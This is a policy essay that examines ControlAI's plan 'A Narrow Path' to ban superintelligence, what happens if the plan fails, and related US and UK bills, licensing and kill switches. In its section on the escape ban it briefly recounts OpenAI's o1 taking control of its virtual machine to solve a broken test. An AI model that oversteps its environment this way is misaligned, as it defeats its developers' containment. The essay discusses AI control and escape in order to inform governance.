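# What A Narrow Path says should happen if its plan to prohibit superintelligence fails

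## What A Narrow Path proposes and what counts as a fallback

*A Narrow Path* is a plan to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published it in October 2024, with the group's founder and director, Andrea Miotti, as lead author. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), the last two writing under forum names, posted a summary with the same title on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

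A Narrow Path proposes a plan in three stages. National laws and a treaty would first prohibit superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions would then keep the prohibition in place. Once those are established, researchers would work towards very powerful AI that humans can control. The paper argues that superintelligence could kill everyone, so by its own account a failure at any stage would be grave. The plan could fail because a law goes unenforced, a government cheats, or twenty years pass without anyone finding a safe design. A fallback is a plan for what people should do in such a case.

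*A Narrow Path* is written for policymakers. It assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction and looks for a response that would solve the problem for at least twenty years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together instead of one country imposing its will on the rest. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), Miotti likened the work to checking a mathematical proof. One supposes that every measure is in place and asks whether one would then expect superintelligence to stay unbuilt for twenty years. This is a good way to find holes in a set of measures, but it is much less useful to a government deciding what to do when half of the measures are missing, because it starts by assuming that they all exist.

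*A Narrow Path* presents its plan as unfinished. It says that nobody has a full solution, and that Miotti and his co-authors looked for a comprehensive plan, found none, and wrote one for others to improve. Other plans have followed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that would halt dangerous development until it can proceed safely, with no set term. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* to spread the development of superintelligence over many years. ControlAI followed with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to persuade lawmakers country by country. A gap in a first attempt from 2024 is easier to excuse than the same gap in a treaty text, but anyone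 who wants to turn the plan into law will still have to fill it.

### The three phases

Phase 0, called Safety, consists of institutions, laws and policies that A Narrow Path says countries should put in place immediately. Its goal is to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next twenty years.

Phase 1, Stability, would protect those controls from rivalry between states and from rogue developers. Its main institutions are an international inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a joint research body called GUARD. The goal is an international system of AI oversight that does not collapse over time.

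Phase 2, Flourishing, is a research programme to lay the scientific foundations for "transformative AI under human control", meaning AI powerful enough to automate a great deal of human work while remaining a tool. Miotti distinguishes this sharply from superintelligence. Researchers would first have to learn to measure intelligence and to predict how capable a system will be before building it.

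A Narrow Path attaches the qualifier "with correct execution" to the goals of both Phase 0 and Phase 1. Given correct execution, the Phase 0 measures "should" prevent superintelligence for twenty years, and the Phase 1 measures "should" produce lasting oversight. The qualifier is reasonable, but it covers only one of the two ways the measures could fail. The first is bad execution, such as a legislature weakening the law or a regulator lacking the staff to apply it, and the plan makes no promise about that case. The second is a flaw in the design, where everyone does exactly what the plan requires and a laboratory still reaches superintelligence by a method nobody foresaw. The only allowance for that case is the word "should". The summary contains no instructions for governments in either case.

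The goal of Phase 2 has no such qualifier because it is written for a world in which both earlier phases have succeeded. It begins "With the development of rogue superintelligence prevented and a stable international system in place". But Phase 0 could partly succeed and Phase 1 fail. For example, the United States and Europe might have strict laws while no inspection agency exists and China has signed nothing. The summary gives a government in that position no guidance on whether to begin Phase 2 research anyway, wait, or try Phase 1 again.

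Miotti described the phases in the same conditional way in the podcast interview. If the world holds off superintelligence, it will then face the problem of international competition, and once people are safe and the international system is stable, they can build a flourishing future. The question of whether the phases must run strictly in sequence came up at a November 2024 webinar on the plan, where Miotti was a panellist. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, published the questions the panel had no time to answer. One audience member feared that if governments did not address the concentration of power until Phase 1, one or two states or individuals might already have entrenched themselves for decades. Robert Whitfield, a panellist who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that he was not sure the plan rules out overlap. He wrote that people can work on Phase 1 before they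 complete Phase 0, but that pausing the race has to come first.

Whitfield did not write the plan, so his reading does not establish what its authors intended, but it is sensible, not least because the treaty already belongs to Phase 0. Overlapping the phases saves time, but one phase still depends on another, since an inspection agency that opens early has nothing to inspect if no country has passed the laws.

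### What Phase 0 would prohibit

Phase 0 consists of six policies: four prohibitions, a licensing regime and a treaty. None would stop AI development in general, and Miotti expects AI to transform work and education during the twenty years even without superintelligence.

The central prohibition is on superintelligence itself, but this is not enough because nobody knows where superintelligence begins. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that with a proper science of intelligence, governments could draw a line, apply a safety factor as engineers do, and let developers work below it. That science does not exist yet. Developers cannot say before they train a model exactly what it will be able to do, and they sometimes discover new abilities a year after testing it. A Narrow Path therefore also prohibits properties that are easier to recognise and that, according to the paper, would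 make every other limit worthless.

Of these, the ban on AIs that improve other AIs drew the most argument. Miotti says that systems which improve themselves or their successors can outgrow any limit, faster than people can follow. To limit the ban's scope, A Narrow Path introduces the term "found systems" for AI that developers grow through mathematical optimisation, such as ChatGPT, as opposed to software that people write by hand, such as a spreadsheet program. The ban applies where one found system improves another, and the case Miotti most wanted to stop was GPT-4 giving considerable help in the development of GPT-5. People could still improve AI by their own efforts, and companies could still use AI to design chips or to transcribe a meeting of AI developers.

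The hard case is an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's models. Miotti would leave such cases to the courts, and acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up their engineers in this way in 2024.

Some readers of the forum post of *A Narrow Path* objected to its ban on using found systems to build or improve other found systems. One suspected that the ban would be too unpopular to pass or, if diluted, too weak to be useful, and that it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed. The authors answered that their definition limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activities. A reader objected that nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT, counts as a found system. That is true, but the ban affects ChatGPT only when someone uses it to build or improve another such system, so a lawyer could still draft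 contracts with it. The main difficulty is that the burden falls almost entirely on a few AI companies with the money and motive to resist, so this is probably the most vulnerable of the four prohibitions to bad execution.

The plan would also ban AIs that can escape their environment, meaning the digital or physical confines set by their developers. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, reported in September 2024. The testers had given o1 a computer security challenge that happened to be broken. By Miotti's account, the model gained control of the virtual machine it was running in, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It broke through one barrier but did not leave the server. Under the plan, developers would have to show that they are not intentionally building systems with this ability. If they discover it in a system, they would have to remove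 or constrain it, or give up the system if they can do neither.

Finally, the plan would prohibit systems without predictable bounds. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to be able to state what a system will and will not do before they deploy it. This is fairly easy for narrow systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produces only protein structures. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to supply a safety justification, meaning evidence that the model lacks particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Miotti suggested that one acceptable justification would be a guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from its other material. He thinks developers can put bounds on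 general systems in principle but said that nobody had done it. On a strict reading, the rule would have kept the general-purpose chatbots of 2024 off the market until their developers could do so.

A Narrow Path adds licensing to its prohibitions. Developers would need permission from a national regulator to train or deploy a model above a compute threshold, a set number of calculations used in training. Because that number is only a rough guide to ability, a model that outperforms human remote workers would also count as above the threshold. The treaty would commit countries to common rules, since a ban in one country achieves little if laboratories in another carry on.

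### Four kinds of failure provision

A failure provision is anything that a plan lays down for the event that one of its measures does not work. People use the word "fallback" loosely for all such provisions, but they do different jobs:

- A penalty punishes whoever breaks a rule, so that the rule keeps working. A driver who parks in front of a fire station gets a fine.
- An adjustment rule changes a measure in a set way when circumstances change. A tenancy agreement may raise the rent each year in line with prices.
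- A backup layer is another safeguard against the same danger, already operating when one safeguard fails. A bicycle has a brake on each wheel.
- A fallback is a different course of action to follow once a measure has failed. A couple who want to marry in a garden also book a hall, in case of rain.

People who turn to a fallback stop relying on what failed. The couple do this when they give up on the garden. The driver who pays a fine and the tenant do not, because the same parking rules and the same lease still apply to them.

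This matters because each kind of provision has its own weakness. Fines are useless once the authority that issues them is no longer willing or able to do so. A rule that ties rent to prices is designed for inflation and won't help if the building burns down. Two brakes are safer than one, but neither may work on ice. A plan may therefore have many penalties and backup layers and still leave people with no idea what to do if they all fail.

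A fallback also needs a trigger, an event that everyone can recognise as the moment to change course, and a person with the authority to act on it. Miotti said in the interview that most of the paths ahead lead to a bad outcome. Whitfield, answering another question from the webinar, wrote that if the world does not achieve Phase 0, "then you can start to talk about dystopia". Both predictions may be right, but neither includes a trigger or a person to act on it, so a minister who agreed with them would still not know what to do.

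At least one critic, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, has faulted the plan for "a lack of planning for black-swan events", meaning rare shocks that few people see coming. Giftson reviewed the six Phase 0 policies during a research sprint in June 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* page reproduces the project's abstract. A project from a short sprint is thin evidence by itself. Still, Giftson's remedies are mostly further prevention, including oversight that starts with chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Giftson conceded that even these would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence, though they might leave the world better prepared if someone built it.

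### Steps in sequence and layers in parallel

How much a plan needs fallbacks depends on how its parts fit together. The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate this, since nobody has reliable figures for the real measures.

When each step of a plan can begin properly only if the one before it has succeeded, the whole plan can be likely to fail even if each step is likely to succeed. For example, if there are three steps and each succeeds 70% of the time once reached, the chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

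Layers in parallel behave differently. Suppose four safeguards guard against the same danger, each fails 30% of the time, and one working safeguard is enough. If the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, all four fail together with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Defence in depth, the practice of setting several safeguards against one danger, is appealing because mediocre safeguards can together make a very good defence.

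The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that defeats all four at once, such as a new government that stops enforcing them. In the other 90% of cases they fail independently, as before. The chance of total failure is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008, or about 11%, more than thirteen times the earlier figure. A fifth safeguard of the same sort would lower this only to about 10%, but halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to below 6%.

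Miotti calls the approach of Phase 0 "defense in depth", which fits some of its measures. If a new training method slips a model under the compute threshold, for example, the comparison with remote workers may still expose it. The description fits the prohibitions less well. Miotti defended the ban on AIs that improve AIs on the ground that such systems would nullify every other defence, and said much the same about AIs that can escape. If that is right, these bans are not backups, because the failure of one can undo the others. If four measures each hold 70% of the time and all of them are needed, they contain the danger only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If any one of them is enough, they contain it more than 99% of the time. Phase 0 mixes the two arrangements, and by Miotti's argument the most important prohibitions are closer to the first.

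Even excellent layers of safeguards in Phase 0 would strengthen only one of the plan's three phases. Suppose Phase 0 succeeds 89% of the time, and Phases 1 and 2 each succeed 70% of the time. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.89 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44%. If Phases 1 and 2 each had a fallback that worked in half of the cases where the phase failed, each would succeed 85% of the time, and the chance for the whole plan would rise to 64% without any change to the original measures. That rescue rate assumes that someone prepared the fallbacks in advance. Governments that had to invent one after a treaty had collapsed, with laboratories already racing, would probably do worse.

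## If governments act late or not at all

*A Narrow Path* says countries should start Phase 0 immediately. By December 2026, two years after the plan came out, governments had come no closer to adopting it than two bills, one in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament, and neither was likely to pass. The plan could therefore fail at the outset, because governments never start it or start it only after companies have built something it would have banned.

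The summary of *A Narrow Path* does not cover what should happen if governments act late or not at all. It has no advice for a country that can pass the licensing regime but none of the prohibitions, or for one deciding whether to act before its rivals. It also leaves out models that already exist when a law passes, which are the most pressing problem if governments start late. The forum reader who thought the ban on AIs improving AIs was too unpopular to pass also wanted "more focus on reactive policy", meaning rules that take hold in response to events, but the authors' reply did not take this up.

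### Persuading lawmakers country by country

ControlAI's response to government inaction is the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign that any citizen or organisation can join. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then take those policies to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and try to get each to take a position. ControlAI asks lawmakers to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, require companies to show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and license advanced AI development.

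These policies come from Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, which puts the treaty in the same phase as the national laws. Under the campaign, individual nations pass their laws first and then build "consensus and pressure" for a treaty. ControlAI's outline of the campaign leaves out the twenty-year term, the joint research body GUARD and the research programme of Phase 2, but it adds a way to get laws passed.

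Campaigners can also give any government a short policy brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Its proposal would turn AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, into regulators. A company would need their permission to train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). If a developer broke one of the prohibitions, the regulator could delete its AI systems. That would give a government some power over models that already exist, if it knows where all the copies are.

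ControlAI argues for going first because each country that commits makes a worldwide restriction more likely. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, made a similar argument for Britain in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wants the UK to prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states, and thinks it has the standing to do so because it held the first AI safety summit and founded the first AI safety institute. This is reasonable diplomacy but weak protection, since a British ban would not bind a laboratory in California or Beijing. The United States could achieve much more by going first, but it would also give up more, and the usual American argument against doing so is the fear of losing to China.

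The campaign assumes that governments fail to act mainly because lawmakers have not heard about the danger. Some evidence supports this. In a pilot of less than three months, more than 20 UK parliamentarians, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed, gave public support. By autumn 2026, the MP Alex Sobel counted more than 125 parliamentarians in the coalition. But a backbencher risks very little by signing a statement, and ministers have not yet given their support.

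Ignorance is not the main obstacle in Washington. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump uses the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", but his reasoning applies even more strongly to actual superintelligence. The Direct Institutional Plan offers little against a leader who has heard the warnings and prefers to race. It also sets no date or event at which campaigners should conclude that persuasion has failed and try something else. The plan is a serious attempt to make the first step of *A Narrow Path* succeed, but it is not a fallback if that step fails.

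### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a pause on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public.

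The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar's announcement early in the month, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The finished bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The earlier wording would have permanently banned AI that only matches human ability. Both versions also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

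Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors have planned, at least on paper, for a ban that comes too late, but it is unclear whether officials could destroy a system that is far better at planning than they are.

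Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar has acknowledged the objection from some people in the technology industry that the United States should not impose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the worry about China. The bill addresses that worry by instructing the new department to pursue international agreements with the State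 Department.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and suggested that it might win some Republican support. This is a sensible fallback for the legislation because it keeps the prohibition that the others most depend on.

### The British bill and the Canadian campaign

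ControlAI drafted the UK's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with a parliamentary lawyer, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids any comparison with human intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure, but a court would have to decide whether a system could defeat the army before anyone had seen it do so.

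The bill therefore also covers four precursor skills in AI: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, each without meaningful human direction. A developer who deliberately tries to improve one of these skills materially would commit the same offence as one who sets out to build superintelligence, and so might a developer who is reckless about the risk. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, the court would order the models, data and hardware involved to be forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed.

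The bill would also require the Home Secretary, within six months of its becoming law, to prepare plans for three events: an AI system approaching a dangerous level in a precursor skill; any activity, in the UK or abroad, that looks likely to produce a superintelligence; and a superintelligence that someone is already building or running. The plans would have to cover the response of the armed forces, intelligence services and police, the continuity of government and critical infrastructure, coordination with allies, and what to tell the public. Officials would have to rehearse them every six months.

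The bill is much closer to a fallback than anything in the summary of *A Narrow Path*, because it has recognisable triggers and names a minister who must act on them. But it requires only that plans exist. It does not specify what the armed forces should do about a superintelligence in another country's data centre, and if the warnings about superintelligence are right, there may be nothing useful they could do. The first two triggers are more valuable than the third because they leave time to act.

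The government has declined to support the bill because it does not consider a ban the "right approach", according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, but it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government, very rarely become law. Sobel hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to put AI safety on the group's agenda. He and ControlAI are also promoting a smaller step, an amendment for an AI "kill switch", which could define superintelligence in law for the first time, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

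In Canada the campaign is at an earlier stage. ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months and giving evidence to four parliamentary committees. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which supporters sign, asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Because few of the leading developers are based in Canada, this may be a better use of effort than a domestic ban.

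### Whether the bills would outlaw today's AI

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the American bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and others include hacking and the ability to deceive humans. Schlangen cites the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the leading companies' current models would be illegal under the bill. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

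Casar had said at the bill's launch that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. This is a fair reply to anyone worried about spam filters or tumour detection, but it does not address Schlangen's point about the most capable general models. The sponsors could consistently answer that they want to stop exactly these models, and their press release suggests they believe this. If that is their position, they should say so plainly, since banning possession of a model that millions of people use is a much bigger request than banning a future superintelligence. The summary's provision for removing dangerous capabilities might let companies avoid the ban, if anyone can reliably remove the ability to do AI research from a model that is good at programming and mathematics.

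Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because a law that waited for harm would apply only when it was too late to enforce. A better criticism is that the bill is poorly drafted. It uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and lawyers could argue for years about when AI "greatly" accelerates research.

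The British bill is more precise on this point, and more lenient. It would ban work towards AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. This rule would probably allow an OpenAI researcher to use code written by a language model, the hard case that Miotti would have left to the courts. It would probably also allow a company to have AI do most of the work on a project if staff approve each stage. *A Narrow Path* set out to stop GPT-4 from giving considerable help in the development of GPT-5, but its own publisher's bill would allow that help if a human signed off on it. For the precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such test for the approval of AI research, so an engineer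 who clicks "approve" on proposals all day might satisfy the rule.

ControlAI probably had to accept some compromise of this kind, because companies have changed how they work since 2024. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. As a rough calculation, if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, a company that stopped using AI in its research would fall below 1.5. It would lose more than a quarter of its current speed, while competitors outside the ban would lose none.

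In October 2024, a law against AIs improving AIs would mostly have forbidden something that companies hoped to do. Now it would require them to stop doing it, which is a greater demand. They could comply, since they still have the engineers who worked without these tools, but their models would keep the improvements that AI has already found, and their researchers would still know about them.

### What governments lose by waiting

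Miotti has argued throughout 2026 that the time to act is running out. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) points out that advanced AI still depends on a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines TSMC needs, and Nvidia designs most of the best chips. Data centres that use as much power as a small city are also easy to see from space. But algorithms are improving and chips may become smaller and more efficient, so within a few years building superintelligence might take too few resources for anyone to monitor.

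In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an alarming incident that stops short of catastrophe. Miotti's June essay gives good reason to doubt that such incidents lead to a ban. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of models before release, and then with export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos and a scaled-back version of it. The government acted quickly, but against one company's models and mostly over one kind of danger.

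The most systematic account of the consequences of delay is Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He assumes that they would do it by banning training runs above a compute threshold, moving AI chips into monitored data centres and restricting some research. He then describes fifteen ways they could lose this option and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

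| Barnett's grade | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep becoming more efficient; a new approach needs far less computing power, or models gain dangerous abilities by running for longer; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI models that act autonomously |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new chip production; developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
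| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; nobody deters or punishes violations |

Most of the political obstacles in the table are reversible, but the technical ones mostly are not. A government can free itself from the influence of AI companies at the next election, and a state that refuses inspections can later accept them, but a more efficient training method stays known once someone discovers it. Governments may well change course late, but by then the tools that would have worked earlier may no longer be enough.

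A dangerous model that already exists is the hardest case. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm or substantially help to build one that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to police small clusters everywhere instead of a small number of enormous data centres. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the files of the best openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Even a country that had deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals. The provisions for deletion and destruction in ControlAI's policy brief and in both bills would therefore work against a careless company that cooperates, but much less well against anyone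 who expected the police.

AI that can do AI research removes another safeguard, the small number of people who can advance the most capable models. Barnett thinks this scarcity would help governments enforce limits on research, because a state would struggle to recruit those people for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Regular interviews with them might help too. Neither safeguard works if copies of a model do the research.

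Barnett does not say when the window will close and doubts that anyone could know, so he recommends caution. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 15% chance each year of some irreversible event that makes a ban unworkable. The chance that a ban could still work after three years is then 0.85³, or 61%. Suppose also that governments have a 5% chance of adopting a ban today, but would have a 50% chance after a frightening accident in three years. The late ban then has a 31% chance of being both adopted and workable, about six times the chance of an early one.

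On these figures, governments are more likely to need a late version of the plan than an early one, which is a reason to prepare the late version. It is not a reason to wait, because a campaign that fails today can try again after the accident. This conclusion depends on the yearly chance of an irreversible event. If that is 50%, the late ban has only a 6% chance, and Miotti is right to put nearly all the effort into acting now.

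### Agreeing now to stop later

Governments that will not ban superintelligence today could still keep the ability to do so. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, and that policies to preserve the option would cost relatively little. Most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, so tracking chips is easier now than it will be later. A country that cannot yet pass the prohibitions in Phase 0 should still adopt other parts of it, starting with the measures that would take longest to build in an emergency, such as chip tracking and an inspectorate with trained staff, and pass the bans when it has the votes.

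Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty that follows a similar logic. An international network of AI safety institutes would rigorously oversee developers above a compute threshold, auditing their models, information security and governance. This oversight would begin at once, and the network could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

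Such a treaty is easier to join than the one in *A Narrow Path* because a state can sign it without first agreeing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It also settles in advance who would decide to stop. Governments that turned to *A Narrow Path* only after an accident would have to create that authority during the crisis.

Auditors learn most about a model by testing it after training, but by then, if Barnett is right, a dangerous model is already very hard to contain. The institutes would therefore have to order the pause based on weaker models and forecasts, against companies with a lot of money at stake. The British bill deals with this timing problem better than the word "unacceptable" does, because it would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no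 rule. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons.

An international body would need a similar power to act early, and governments would have to accept its decisions. The current American president told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so he would be unlikely to agree to that in advance. He or a successor might agree after an accident, but the institutes could use the power only if the inspectors and chip records were already in place.

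## If a company breaks its licence or a national regulator fails

Even if a country passes the Phase 0 laws in time and hires inspectors, a company may break the rules or the regulator may fail to enforce them. *A Narrow Path* has many provisions against disobedient companies, but nearly all of them need a working regulator.

### Who needs a licence

ControlAI's later policy brief for governments develops the licensing regime into three licences. A developer would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To get one, it would submit a plan for reducing the risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down if the risks became unacceptable. A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if its machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are, as banks do. A company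 that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a little over three years to train a model of 10²⁵ FLOP. Any single site that could do it faster needs a compute licence, so an illegal training run usually requires both the developer and the owner of the data centre to break the rules, unless they are the same company. A developer could also avoid using a licensed site by spreading a 100-day run over about twelve sites that are each just below the limit, if it could make them work together.

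ControlAI wants licensing to cover a model before, during and after its development. Before training, the regulator can judge only a plan, so if it never reviewed the licence, it would miss most of the danger.

The prohibitions would apply to everyone, including developers below the thresholds. Under the rule against escape, the regulator could forbid a system to use outside networks even if the developer had authorised this.

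### What a safety justification must show

The safety justification comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers call it a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent third party, such as an auditor, reviews it, and then the decision-makers read it, who may be the company's own directors or a regulator.

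In ControlAI's proposal, a company could not develop or deploy a system without making a robust case about every ability that worries the regulator. This puts the burden of proof on the company. If nobody could tell whether a model was dangerous, it would stay off the market, even if the regulator had found no problem with it.

A refusal, however, usually comes after the model already exists. Nobody can yet make such a case for a general-purpose model before training it, so the regulator would mostly be judging finished models, and a company that failed would still have the model's files on its servers. The law would need to require the company to delete or guard those files, and the regulator would need to check that it did.

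A safety case also applies only to "a particular setting". For example, a case that a chatbot is safe for the public covers the chatbot with all of its filters and monitoring, but not the same model when engineers test it without those safeguards.

### What the regulator may do after a breach

According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the plan from a 2025 research sprint, the regulators in *A Narrow Path* could stop a training run or project, permanently revoke a licence, dismiss the team responsible and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve the company and auction its assets. ControlAI's brief adds an AI Security Board that would set the thresholds and could order companies to shut down models or applications.

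| Power or duty | Kind of provision | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a licence, dismiss a team, prosecute individuals | Penalty | Nobody expects to get caught |
| Dissolve the company and auction its assets | Penalty | The buyer carries on with the same work |
| Stop a training run or project | Backup layer | The regulator learns of it after the run has finished |
| Order the shutdown of a model in use | Backup layer | Copies exist that the company does not control |
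| Cloud providers check their customers and can cut them off | Backup layer | The developer owns the data centre |
| The Board changes the thresholds | Adjustment rule | Its scientific advice is out of date |

Each of these provisions restores the licensing regime or enforces it more harshly, and none gives governments a fallback for when licensing has stopped working.

The penalties on individuals are probably the most useful. A company that expects to earn an enormous amount from reaching superintelligence first may accept a fine as a cost of business, but its engineers are unlikely to accept prison. The auction is the strangest penalty, because the people most willing to pay for an AI company's chips and models are other AI companies, so a sale could hand a forbidden model to a competitor. The British bill handles this better, because courts would in most cases have the models, data and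 hardware destroyed.

### Who holds the switch

In an emergency, *A Narrow Path* would have the authorities call on the developer or the compute provider (the company whose data centre runs the model) to shut the model down. Cloud providers would have to build shutdown mechanisms in advance. They would also have to know their customers, which should let them tell which machines to turn off.

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the switch as mainly a set of procedures. An engineer who saw a model misbehave could stop it at once, and a regulator could stop several companies together. World leaders could also warn each other that systems trained with a certain amount of computing power had proved dangerous, so that every country could shut down anything near that level. ControlAI models this on the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which still carries hourly test messages. To keep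 the switch working, all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that did not comply.

The drills are a good idea. They would interrupt services for only ten minutes a year, and a company that could not shut its services down would discover this before an emergency. But a drill for AI services tests the systems customers use, and the most dangerous models may be ones a company has not yet released.

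One reader of the forum post about *A Narrow Path* objected that the company holding the switch might be slow to use it, because doing so would be "costly and painful" for the company. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

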